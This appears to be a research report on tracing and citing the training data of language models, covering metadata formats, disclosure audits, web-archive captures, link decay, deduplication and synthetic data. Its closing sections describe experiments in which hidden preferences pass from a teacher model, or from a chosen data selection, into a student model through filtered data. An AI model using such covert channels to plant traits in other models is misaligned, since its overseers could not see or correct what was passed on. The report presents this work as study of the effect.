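Several existing formats can link a model to its data. Model cards are the descriptive pages that accompany models on Hugging Face. FAIR4ML is a metadata vocabulary for machine-learning models that extends schema.org, which many websites use to describe their content to search engines. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and datasets.

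| Format | Fields for training data | What the OLMo 2 record would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | `datasets`, `base_model` | Versions, amounts, training stages |
| DataCite metadata (4.6) | `relatedIdentifier`, `relationType` with values such as HasPart and IsDerivedFrom | A relation that means "trained on" |
| FAIR4ML | `trainedOn`, `validatedOn`, `testedOn`, `evaluatedOn`, `fineTunedFrom` | Amounts and repeats |
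| SPDX 3.0 | `AIPackage`, `DatasetPackage`, a `trainedOn` relationship, `dataPreprocessing`, `verifiedUsing` for checksums | A way to pass on scholarly credit |
| CycloneDX | `datasets` inside `modelCard`, with `owners`, `stewards` and `custodians` | A way to pass on scholarly credit |

Model cards are the most visible format that developers use to list datasets, but they contain the least information. In Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 7B*, the `datasets` field lists only the pretraining and mid-training mixtures, without version numbers. A proposed revision of the card lists Dolma in place of the pretraining mixture, so the training data a reader finds could depend on the revision. The page for the first post-trained version, Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-SFT*, lists only the dataset of example answers, so a reader has to go back to the base model to find the other 3.9 trillion tokens.

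The formats work better together. A FAIR4ML record could use `trainedOn` to link OLMo 2 7B to olmo-mix-1124. DataCite metadata could then use `HasPart` to link the mixture to DCLM-Baseline, and `IsDerivedFrom` to link DCLM-Baseline to Common Crawl. These links can continue for as many levels as there are identifiers, so they avoid the limit on Complex Citation Objects. It would make sense to keep the full provenance in these links and generate the shorter citation list from them.

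*SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that does part of this for scientific datasets. It records each file with a checksum, each processing step with its inputs and outputs, and the person or system responsible. It also links datasets to models and marks whether a model used the data for training, validation or evaluation.

A link in metadata earns credit only if a citation index collects it. Crossref, which registers DOIs for most scholarly articles, has a test version of an index with over 700,000 data citations. STM's *Crossref launches new data citation API endpoint in beta* explains that the index draws on references and relationships that Crossref's members deposit. A `datasets` field on Hugging Face isn't deposited with Crossref, so on its own it would not add to any citation count there.

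### How complete the documentation is

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, conducted the best-known audit of training datasets. The group examined more than 1,800 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use to fine-tune models. They traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence, and compared the licence with the one shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and their error rates exceeded 50%. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues note in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) that some of the licences shown on the sites allowed more than the datasets' creators had intended.

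Jewitt and colleagues also counted how many models have a named dataset. They started from the 148,729 Hugging Face models with at least one "like" in August 2025 and added the models these descend from. They could link about 26% of this group to a dataset, counting datasets listed for an ancestor. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that training datasets were disclosed for 14%. The two figures come from different samples and tests, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend.

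Dataset names were also unreliable. The models referred to 12,514 distinct datasets, but Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. The name often left out the organisation the dataset belonged to, a problem that persistent identifiers are meant to prevent. Attribution was even less reliable. When datasets came with their full licence text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on them kept the notice.

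For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had annotators check 2,875 heavily downloaded Hugging Face models by hand. The share of downloads going to models whose training data were both disclosed and available was 79.3% up to 2022, then fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. Because these figures measure downloads, the fall reflects a shift in popularity towards less documented models as well as any change in what developers disclose.

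Disclosure can also decline within one family of models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 models and model groups with downloadable weights on 24 indicators of pretraining disclosure. The average score was 8.9, and OLMo 2 scored 17. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and the proportion of each, while later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions. OLMo 3 also scored 17. It gained a point for describing its mix of subjects but lost the one OLMo 2 had earned for naming the other models it depended on.

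One of the 24 indicators comes close to a training-data record because it requires a list of the five largest public datasets by volume. Of the 27 entries that released weights but little else, one met it. Islam and Zaman counted older documentation only if the new release stated that it still applied, so some of the losses may only reflect missing cross-references. An AI model drafted the scores and both authors checked them in turn, so there is no independent measure of the scoring's consistency. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still hold, which would be a small addition to a versioned record.

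Curation gets less attention than dataset names. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that developers had fully documented data curation for 7 of 39 models. It also points out that a fine-tuned model may inherit its base model's abilities without the documentation.

Even a complete list would depend on what each dataset's page claims. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources that developers use to train models to handle harmful content or to test them on it, filling in the same 31 fields for each of 25 Hausa, Swahili and French parts. Some text that its publishers described as the work of native speakers was machine translation from English. They also found the same raw text under several dataset names, because successive teams had added new labels to it. A training-data record that listed those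 datasets would credit each team for its labels, but it would count the text several times and might never name the people who wrote it.

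## Web pages without fixed versions or named authors

The draft record for OLMo 2 covers nearly all of its web pages with one entry, DCLM-Baseline. Replacing that entry with more specific ones would require a citation for every page. This is difficult because websites rarely give a page a version number or a DOI, but the archives that supply the pages record details about each one that can help.

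### One captured page and the eight principles

Common Crawl uses a page about emergency services from an American hospital group's website as an example of its text files. The record gives the page's address, the time of capture (15:30:35 UTC on 4 December 2013), the length of the text (5,765 bytes) and a digest, a checksum of the stored content. Every capture also belongs to a named snapshot, such as CC-MAIN-2025-47, which holds 2.29 billion pages fetched between 6 and 19 November 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). An index has one row per page with a pointer to the page's bytes, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, so a reader can find one capture without downloading the whole crawl.

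The hospital did not assign its page a version, but the date of the capture can serve as one. FORCE11's glossary allows a "timeslice" or access date to stand in for a formal version. The table applies FORCE11's eight principles to the hospital page.

| Principle | How the captured page does |
|---|---|
| Importance | Nothing in the record stands in the way, but scholars would have to start treating such pages as citable data |
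| Credit and attribution | The record has no field for an author |
| Evidence | A writer who relies on the page can cite the capture, but a model's answer doesn't show which pages it depends on |
| Unique identification | Each record has its own identifier, but no registry keeps it working as DataCite does for a DOI |
| Access | Common Crawl offers its copy free of charge, even if the live page has gone |
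| Persistence | The description lasts only as long as Common Crawl keeps the file and its index |
| Specificity and verifiability | The capture time and digest let a reader confirm that the text is the same |
| Interoperability and flexibility | Libraries and archives share the file format, though it isn't a citation format |

The page does best on verifiability and worst on credit, but even its verifiability has limits. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), the standard for web archive files, requires only four fields (identifier, length, date and record type), so a file from another archive may have no digest. Common Crawl also cuts off very long pages, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since then. A digest can confirm that a reader has the same truncated copy, but not that the copy is complete.

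Repeated captures can also provide a version history that the site never kept. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites from October 2012 to June 2025. They reduced 1.88 billion captures of HTML pages to 111 million distinct texts. For each text, they kept its addresses, its capture times and links to other texts served at the same address. About a third of the texts appeared in at least two crawls. The history has gaps. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that a single crawl reaches only about 46% of the academic web it could reach, so a page missing from one crawl may still have been online.

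### What text extraction removes

*Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (Common Crawl, 2024) describes the three forms in which Common Crawl publishes each capture. The raw file (WARC) stores the page as the server sent it, along with the technical headers. The metadata file (WAT) lists the headers, the links and the contents of the page's hidden tags, including its title. The text file (WET) has only the plain body text, under a short header with the address and date. If a site names the author or the licence in a hidden tag, that information is in the WARC and WAT files but not in the WET file.

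Developers who run their own extraction on the raw files can lose the same information. They also choose whose words to keep. Idahl and colleagues set their extraction program to leave out readers' comments, which is sensible for a corpus of academic text but removes some contributors.

Extraction also breaks the link to the archive's digest, which covers the stored page, not the cleaned text. Idahl and colleagues give each document a new identifier computed from the extracted text, so another extraction program would probably give the same page a different identifier. Text from their PDFs is even less stable, because the team extracted it with a neural text-recognition model. Only 36% of the byte-identical files it later downloaded produced the stored text again. A corpus therefore needs one digest for the page and another for the text.

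Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, recommend recording each document's permissions and the supporting metadata, such as the document's address, crawl date, headers and HTML metadata. Where space is short, Common Crawl's identifier for the capture, which FineWeb keeps, may be enough, since it can be used to find the raw file. The corpus then depends on Common Crawl to keep that file available.

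### Missing authors and unreliable licences

Many pages would have no named author even if a developer kept every tag, because organisations usually publish pages like the hospital's unsigned. An easy solution is to name the organisation as creator, just as the survey citation names the ISSP Research Group. FORCE11's principles include the caveat that no single style of attribution suits all data.

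Citing the site in place of an author works badly for platforms where users write the content. Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts, as Techdirt notes in its coverage of lawsuits over scraping, so a citation to Reddit would credit the host for other people's writing. Corpus builders also merge many people's words into one document. In Common Pile, a corpus from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, a Stack Exchange question and all its answers form one document, as does a full day of messages in an Ubuntu chat channel. Citing either properly would require listing the contributors, many of whom are known only by a username.

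Licence statements could help supply missing author names, because they often appear next to a name. But Baack and colleagues explain that a program can easily detect a link to a Creative Commons licence, but cannot determine which item on the page the licence covers. Suppose a newspaper article under full copyright includes one openly licensed photograph, with the required link to its licence. The program may mark the whole article as openly licensed and credit the photographer with the text.

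EleutherAI searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for the standard Creative Commons marker in the pages' code. Filtering left about 260 million pages containing 222 billion words. When Baack and colleagues wrote, EleutherAI was still measuring how often the marker was wrong, so the error rate behind those figures is unknown. Compilers of a dataset can license their own arrangement of the material, but they can't change the terms on the documents inside it. Many people overlook this and believe that Ai2's Dolma is openly licensed because the compilation has an open licence.

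### How quickly links decay

A citation that gives only a page's live URL will often fail within a few years. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl, so the figure applies to the kind of page used in training corpora.

A link may still work after the text on the page has changed. Idahl and colleagues released their corpus as an index of web addresses with a program for downloading the pages, then tested how much of the corpus a user could rebuild. On 3 August 2026 they tried to fetch 10,000 randomly chosen HTML records and 10,000 PDF records. The results below weight the higher- and lower-quality samples by each group's share of the corpus.

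| Result | HTML pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| The source still downloads | 36% | 40% |
| The text shares at least 80% of its five-word runs with the stored version | 9% | 25% |
| The text is identical | 5% | 8% |

Some failures came from sites that now forbid crawlers, so not all the missing pages are dead. The program failed far more often on older records, downloading 75% of the HTML records from June 2025 but only 19% of those from February 2013.

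The rate of decay doesn't seem to be constant. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* puts the annual turnover of addresses on German university sites at about 27%. If every address faced that risk every year, fewer than 2% of those from February 2013 would have survived to August 2026, well below the 19% that Idahl and colleagues could download. This is probably because most pages disappear early and the survivors are unusually durable. An Old Dominion University study of 27.3 million addresses found this pattern, according to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026).

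The usual remedy is to cite an archived copy of the page. The Internet Archive, the non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine, checked how many dead links its collection could replace. Both percentages below are shares of the whole sample.

| Sample | Links | Dead | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all categories | 5.4 million | 26% | 16% |
| Pew, general web pages | 1 million | 27% | 13% |
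| Links from 2013 New York Times articles | 88,000 | 40% | 38% |
| Old Dominion University | 27.3 million | 65% | 65% |

The last two rows are much too favourable. Old Dominion University took its sample from the Wayback Machine's own index, so the archive had to contain every page. The newspaper links came from articles that the archive had already saved. The row for general web pages is the most useful guide. It shows that the archive held about half of the dead pages overall and 38% of those from 2013. The archive did better on recent pages partly because it had loaded data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. The Internet Archive also relied on the servers' status codes without checking the content, so a page replaced by an error message could count as alive.

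Archives can save only what sites let them collect, and sites are allowing less. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports a Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local news sites in the United States that now limit the Internet Archive's access. The large publishers that began blocking it earlier feared that AI companies would take training data from the archive. Reddit gave a similar reason in August 2025 when it restricted the archive to Reddit's homepage, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The archive can no longer collect Reddit posts and comments, including new replies of the kind that Li and colleagues used to train their quality classifier. Demand for training data is therefore making it harder to keep the captures needed to cite that data.

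Data in scholarly repositories are safer than web pages, but they can still be lost. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) identified 824 dead repositories and found Wayback Machine snapshots for 680 of them. A snapshot of a repository's web pages may not include the files it held.

### Datasets made of links

Link decay does the most damage when the dataset itself is a list of links. Incidents1M, a collection of labelled photographs of disasters and accidents, is available only as web addresses because of copyright and bandwidth. To collect 100,000 intact images from it, *Theia* (2026) replaced each address that permanently failed with another from the remaining 1.7 million. Another team running the same program a year later would probably get a different 100,000 images but could still give the same citation.

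LAION-5B is the best-known dataset of this kind. The German non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl. It contains 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, but not the images themselves. On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

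LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. In early 2023 it had stored a checksum of every image to stop anyone from substituting different images at the listed addresses. These checksums let LAION clean the dataset without opening any suspect link. Child-protection organisations supplied the checksums of known abuse images, and LAION removed all 2,236 links that matched, many of them probably dead already. It also removed links to possible private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

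Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, one of which also leaves out most pornography. LAION reports a total of 5.53 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion in the original dataset. The filtering it describes removed about 65 million pairs from one version and 176 million from the other, which explains only part of the drop. Someone comparing a model trained on the old dataset with one trained on the new would need to know what accounts for the rest.

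A normal version history would list what had changed, but LAION couldn't publish such a list without showing people where to find illegal images. Instead, anyone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry that is missing from the new version. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, which hide the few illegal ones. This is a good solution, though it loses some transparency because the comparison doesn't show why a particular link was removed.

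A paper that used LAION-5B in 2022 correctly cites its training data, but since the episode, readers can no longer get the full dataset from LAION. Even if they could, many of the images it links to would be gone. The new version is the closest substitute.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids dead links by hosting the images itself. If an image must be removed, the maintainers replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, but each replacement changes the data. The dataset also covers far less than LAION-5B, with about 12 million images, all in the public domain, compared with billions.

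### Deletion requests

Keeping cited data available can conflict with a person's or publisher's wish to have them removed. Common Crawl's current practice favours keeping them. Its *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) says that it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The document adds that a search result of "no captures" doesn't show what Common Crawl stores internally.

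On the day that post appeared, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced that Common Crawl had removed 2 million news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. If Common Crawl handled the request as its post describes, the articles are hidden from searches but still in the files. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding the removal of its members' articles from existing datasets. In the letter, the trade body also questions whether Common Crawl misled publishers about its compliance.

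Common Crawl's technical argument is only partly convincing. Changing a file breaks its checksum, but an archive can publish a replacement and record what it removed. This would be expensive at a scale of many petabytes, and the archive would have to correct every index entry that pointed to a position in the old file.

Data archives' standard answer to this conflict is a tombstone, a public record that remains after the data are gone. FORCE11 recommends such a record in its persistence principle. A tombstone for a deleted news article could give its address, capture time and digest, with the date and reason for the removal. By contrast, Common Crawl keeps the article but hides the entry that would lead a reader to it.

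Common Crawl's opt-out registry gives part of the information a tombstone page would. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal requests it receives so that users of its data would know which material the owners want excluded. The registry records these requests by website, and one entry from a trade association covers more than 900 sites. A developer can use it to filter a corpus by site, but it doesn't show which captures Common Crawl has hidden.

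A tombstone can itself cause harm. Idahl and colleagues warn that an address alone may reveal someone's identity or a sensitive fact about them. In such cases the archive could keep only the digest. Anyone who already has the page could then recognise it, as LAION did with the abuse images, but nobody else would learn its address. However, readers could no longer tell what kind of source had been removed.

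Baack and colleagues note that old versions of a dataset often stay online after its maintainers remove harmful content, and that letting individuals opt out at any time conflicts with keeping a dataset verifiably identical. They advise maintainers to accept removal requests from the start and to urge users to switch to the latest version. The Stack, a collection of GitHub code, lets programmers check whether it includes their work and request removal, using their GitHub accounts to prove their identity, but few web pages are linked to an account that could show who has the right to make such a request.

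Idahl and colleagues give priority to site owners' current wishes, so their download program obeys each site's current rules for crawlers and automatically skips pages that owners have since blocked. This contributes to the low recovery rates. To make up for some of the loss, they may give named researchers temporary access to the stored text for non-commercial replication. The public could still see which pages the corpus contained, and the named researchers could check the exact words.

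### Corpora built from openly licensed text

A developer can avoid many of these problems by choosing sources whose owners have already allowed copying. Common Pile and Common Corpus, the latter from the company Pleias, both combine public-domain and openly licensed text. Baack and colleagues place them in their most open category, for datasets that people can legally share, download and rebuild from the documentation. Because the maintainers can distribute the text itself, a document can still be recovered after its link dies. Publishers also have less reason to demand removal, although a mistaken licence or a privacy complaint could still force a deletion.

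Authorship is clearer for some sources in Common Pile. Researchers upload their own papers to the preprint server arXiv and have to state a licence, and library catalogues list each book's author. But the wikis and chat logs have many contributors per document, so an open licence doesn't make it clear whom to credit.

Restricting a corpus to openly licensed text reduces its coverage considerably. Only about 15% of arXiv papers have a licence that Common Pile accepts. Its academic text comes overwhelmingly from the natural sciences, mathematics and law, because researchers in the humanities and social sciences follow different publishing norms. The 222 billion words of openly licensed web text are less than a tenth of the web text in OLMo 2's pretraining data, even after accounting for words that are more than one token. KL3M, a corpus with stricter legal standards, even excludes material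 under licences like Wikipedia's, because individual contributors could still sue.

Metadata can take a lot of work. Many American books from after 1929, for example, are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but there is no reliable list of them. The US Copyright Office has changed its numbering system several times, so its numbers don't always identify a single work. EleutherAI used a language model to read untidy renewal records and compared them with the original registrations. From the model's error rates for titles and registration numbers, EleutherAI estimated that about 380 of 424,059 books would be wrongly classed as public domain. This estimate assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, but one bad scan could easily spoil both the title and the number, so the true figure may be higher.

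Open licensing also doesn't guarantee that a reader can trace a document. German Commons distributes text from 41 explicitly licensed sources but gives no page addresses, so Idahl and colleagues had to leave it out when they compared the addresses in their corpus with those in others. Their own corpus has an address for every document but no public copy of the text.

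## Copied, merged and machine-written text

A page's address shows where a crawler found a text, but the writer may have published it somewhere else. Suppose the encyclopedia article from the earlier example repeats the laboratory's melting point in a 200-word paragraph, which reaches a training corpus in five forms.

| Form in the corpus | Whom a citation would name | Whom it would probably leave out |
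|---|---|---|
| The encyclopedia's official dump (a bulk download) | The encyclopedia and its editors | The laboratory |
| A mirror site that republishes the article | The mirror's owner | The editors, the laboratory |
| A forum thread that quotes the paragraph | The forum, or the person who posted | The editors, the laboratory |
| A question-answering dataset built on the paragraph | The team that wrote the questions | The laboratory, and the editors if the dataset doesn't name the article |
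| A model's paraphrase | The developer who ran the model | Everyone above |

Even text taken from the dump can lose its reference to the laboratory's paper. Ettinger and colleagues used Wikipedia text from March 2023 and stripped out the markup with a program. Wikipedia's footnotes are part of the markup, so the program would probably remove the reference too.

Some developers add copies on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes Wikipedia Extended, a dataset in which each article is followed by the abstracts of all the pages it links to. If the melting-point paragraph were an abstract, it would also appear in the record of every article that links to its page. The extended dataset has 46 billion words, compared with 15 billion for the plain articles.

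A match between a corpus and a question-answering dataset doesn't show whether the corpus contains the dataset itself or only the text it was built from. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and looked for the contents of 24 well-known tests. They found up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia paragraphs. For reading tests, they searched for the passage and not the question, so a match could be a copy of SQuAD, the original Wikipedia article or a mirror of it.

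Style isn't a reliable guide to a text's source either. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes using a model to rewrite web pages as English Wikipedia articles, with several versions of each page. A rewritten forum thread would then read like an encyclopedia entry, even though no such entry existed.

### How deduplication picks the surviving copy

Removing exact copies is simple. A program computes a hash of each document's text, and documents with the same hash are copies. Ettinger and colleagues did this within each crawl, which removed 24% of the documents, and then across all the crawls, which removed another 43%. Both times they kept an arbitrary copy. A single changed character gives a different hash, so this method would miss a mirror with its own page header.

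MinHash, the method FineWeb uses, catches many near copies. It relies on two pages' Jaccard similarity, the share of word runs they have in common. If the encyclopedia article has 1,000 words and a mirror adds a 50-word header, the two pages share 996 of 1,046 five-word runs, a similarity of about 0.95. A 1,000-word forum thread that quotes only the 200-word paragraph shares 196 of 1,796 runs with the article, a similarity of about 0.11.

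Ettinger and colleagues aimed for a threshold of 0.8. Their settings flag about 90% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 1% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. They then checked the flagged clusters more strictly to remove false matches. The mirror would almost certainly count as a copy if the program compared it with the article, and the forum thread would not.

The later pass that cuts repeated strings of 500 bytes or more might still remove the quotation from the thread. It keeps at least one occurrence of each string, but not necessarily the one in the encyclopedia, so it could cut the paragraph from the article and leave it in the thread.

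Developers use different rules to choose which duplicate to keep. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks them by source, then by document quality, then by fixed tie-breaking rules. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, keeps the longest copy. The table compares these choices and the measured rates of duplication.

| Corpus | Exact copies removed | Near copies removed | Copy that stays |
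|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, web pages | 67% | 23% of the rest | Any exact copy, then the most recently crawled near copy |
| Olmo 3, academic PDFs | Not given | 2.3% | Not given |
| K2-V2, web and curated sources | 8.6 of 48.8 billion documents | Not given | Curated before crawled, then newer before older |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 0.225% of the text, including near copies | Included at left | The longest |

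None of these rules identifies the original. Preferring recent crawls would keep a mirror crawled last month over an encyclopedia page crawled last year. Preferring longer documents would also keep the mirror, because of its extra header. The rule in *K2-V2* comes closest, because it would keep the official dump.

The rates aren't directly comparable. The first pass for K2-V2 looked for exact copies only locally, so its rate of about 18% is better compared with the 24% that Ettinger and colleagues found within single crawls. Their figure for near copies is probably too low, because they split the documents into 32 groups and compared only documents in the same group. If they assigned documents at random, any two near copies would have had a 1 in 32 chance of being compared.

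The Polish figure is also a minimum, because the settings in *Wieszcz-XIX* catch a pair with a similarity of 0.8 only 77% of the time. Comparing whole documents misses partial copying. In a separate test after deduplication, about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents had at least half their text in the training portion of the corpus.

### Keeping a list of the removed copies

The builders of a corpus could credit the copies they discard by publishing a list of them. Ettinger and colleagues removed about 29 billion whole documents as copies. A list pairing each removed document's 16-byte identifier with that of the copy they kept would take about 930 gigabytes, under 3% of the 36.5 terabytes of text they kept, so storage is not the main obstacle.

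Recording the matches while the programs run is harder. A document kept in one pass may be removed in the next, so somebody has to follow each chain of matches to the document that was finally kept. The pass that cuts repeated strings would need a list of positions within documents. Some tools also discard the information needed to record matches. The exact-match pass for K2-V2 used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that shows whether a text has probably appeared before, but not where.

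*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the multilingual corpus of that name, describes a minimal record in which each surviving document carries the number of documents in its cluster, but not their addresses. Developers use that number to decide how often to repeat a document. For K2-V2, a web document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 got a weight of 10. The mirror sites therefore changed the training mix even though their pages had been removed from it.

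Even a full list of a text's copies wouldn't show who wrote it. The earliest date on the list would be when a crawler first captured the text, and a crawler may reach a mirror of an encyclopedia before the encyclopedia itself.

### How merging breaks the chain

Teams that combine datasets face the same problem. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes pooling several multilingual datasets and then removing near copies across the whole pool. When three of the datasets contain the same page, this process keeps one copy. If that copy is labelled only with the dataset it came from, the record leaves out the two other teams that also selected the page.

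Repackaging hides origins more thoroughly than deduplication does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, studied the problems that developers use in the last stage of post-training, where a program can check the answers. They traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million items, spread over many datasets, to just 20 original sources. They worked as follows:

1. They put the datasets in order of release and computed a hash of each problem, to find where it first appeared.
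2. For problems without a match, they searched for others with a similar meaning and had people check the results.
3. They added likely missing sources and repeated the search until fewer than 1% of the problems had no known source.

The second step was necessary because teams reword what they borrow. For example, Eurus-2-RL-Data contains multiple-choice questions from an earlier collection rewritten as open questions, and many later datasets copied the rewritten versions. A citation of one of those later datasets doesn't name the team that rewrote the questions or the people who wrote the original problems. The 20 sources are themselves collections, such as a competition or a website, so tracing individual authors would take further work.

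*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the ancestry of post-training data more broadly. The team started from 83 popular datasets and used AI agents to read the documentation, with people checking doubtful cases. The resulting map contains 430 datasets joined by 971 links. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems in the OLMo 2 record, is a direct source for 14 of the datasets. The agents would have missed any borrowing that wasn't documented.

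The average depth of these chains was 2.92 for mathematics datasets. A Complex Citation Object passes credit only to the datasets on its list, so for many mathematics datasets the credit would stop well before the first source.

Teams also include the same data twice when they can't see which older datasets their sources were built from. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the examples were redundant because the same older dataset had entered through several routes. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in the Omni-Math test, which its makers had not added themselves but had inherited from some of their sources.

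Pretraining corpora have similar chains of sources. About 70% of the pretraining data behind the model in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. The report names the releases, which many developers don't do, but describes its list as not exhaustive. Citing the collection would credit Nvidia for most of the corpus, but readers would still have to find out where Nvidia's text came from.

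### Text written by models

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote or rewrote, now makes up a large part of some corpora. For example, 15.8% of the K2-V2 pretraining mix is web pages followed by questions and answers that another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote about them. That share includes the pages themselves. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.

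The proportion of machine-written text can be much higher in mid-training. In Ettinger and colleagues' mid-training mix for Olmo 3, sources labelled synthetic supply about 57.5 of 100 billion tokens. The label is broad enough to include FLAN, which largely recasts older, human-made datasets as instructions. Across pretraining and mid-training, the labelled sources supply only about 1% of the tokens, though the original web pages may also include unlabelled machine-written text.

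Two of these sources show how synthetic data can hide human work. One contains 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards made from Reddit posts. The other, Wiki To RCQA, contains 3 billion tokens of questions and answers based on Wikipedia, more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the pretraining mix. A record that included only the Wikipedia entry would omit more than half of the material that comes from Wikipedia.

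Other sources in the mix are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. The sources' names suggest that the traces came from Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and Nvidia's version of Llama. Training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model is called distillation. The teacher's training data shaped the traces, but a list of the student's training documents doesn't include that data.

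### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that a reader wouldn't find in the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Two later studies tested when it occurs.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never received the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and compared its answers with those of the untrained model.

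Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. In the results below, the teacher and student started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LoRA is a low-compute training method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters.

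| Study | Animal | Student | How often it named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Wolf | Before training | 8.9% |
| Nief and colleagues | Wolf | LoRA, rank 32, same system prompt in training and test | 50.4% |
| Nief and colleagues | Wolf | The same student, tested without a system prompt | 12.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | Cat | LoRA, rank 1, 25,800 examples | 87% |
| Feng and colleagues | Cat | Full fine-tuning, 25,800 examples | 3% |

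Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also passes on the trait strongly when given 500,000 different examples, so the effect is not just a by-product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues had concluded that it was, and that it was fragile, because in their experiments it disappeared under full fine-tuning and mostly faded when the system prompt changed. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, adding new examples was much more effective than repeating a small dataset. Their highest figures are close to a best case, however, because for each student they reported the result at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, after excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text.

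Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. Most experiments test simple preferences in fairly small models, and it is still unclear which complex behaviours can spread this way. The trait may also change as it spreads. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 favourite colours in which students sometimes picked up a related preference instead of the teacher's.

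In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a favourite country, religion or politician answers ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that refers to that favourite. A model trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if it is unrelated to the teacher. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that people and AI judges can often spot traces of the preference in the filtered text.

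### When the selection carries the trait

A trait can even come from data that no teacher wrote. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that selects examples from existing collections, including one of answers from Stack Exchange. Each example has a question *p*, a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻. The method scores it by how much a system prompt *s*, "You really love owls", shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

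*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

Suppose a model is twice as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one, and three times as likely when given the owl prompt. The score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The researchers kept the top 5% of Stack Exchange examples with a positive score. Student models trained on examples selected this way came to favour owls under some training settings.

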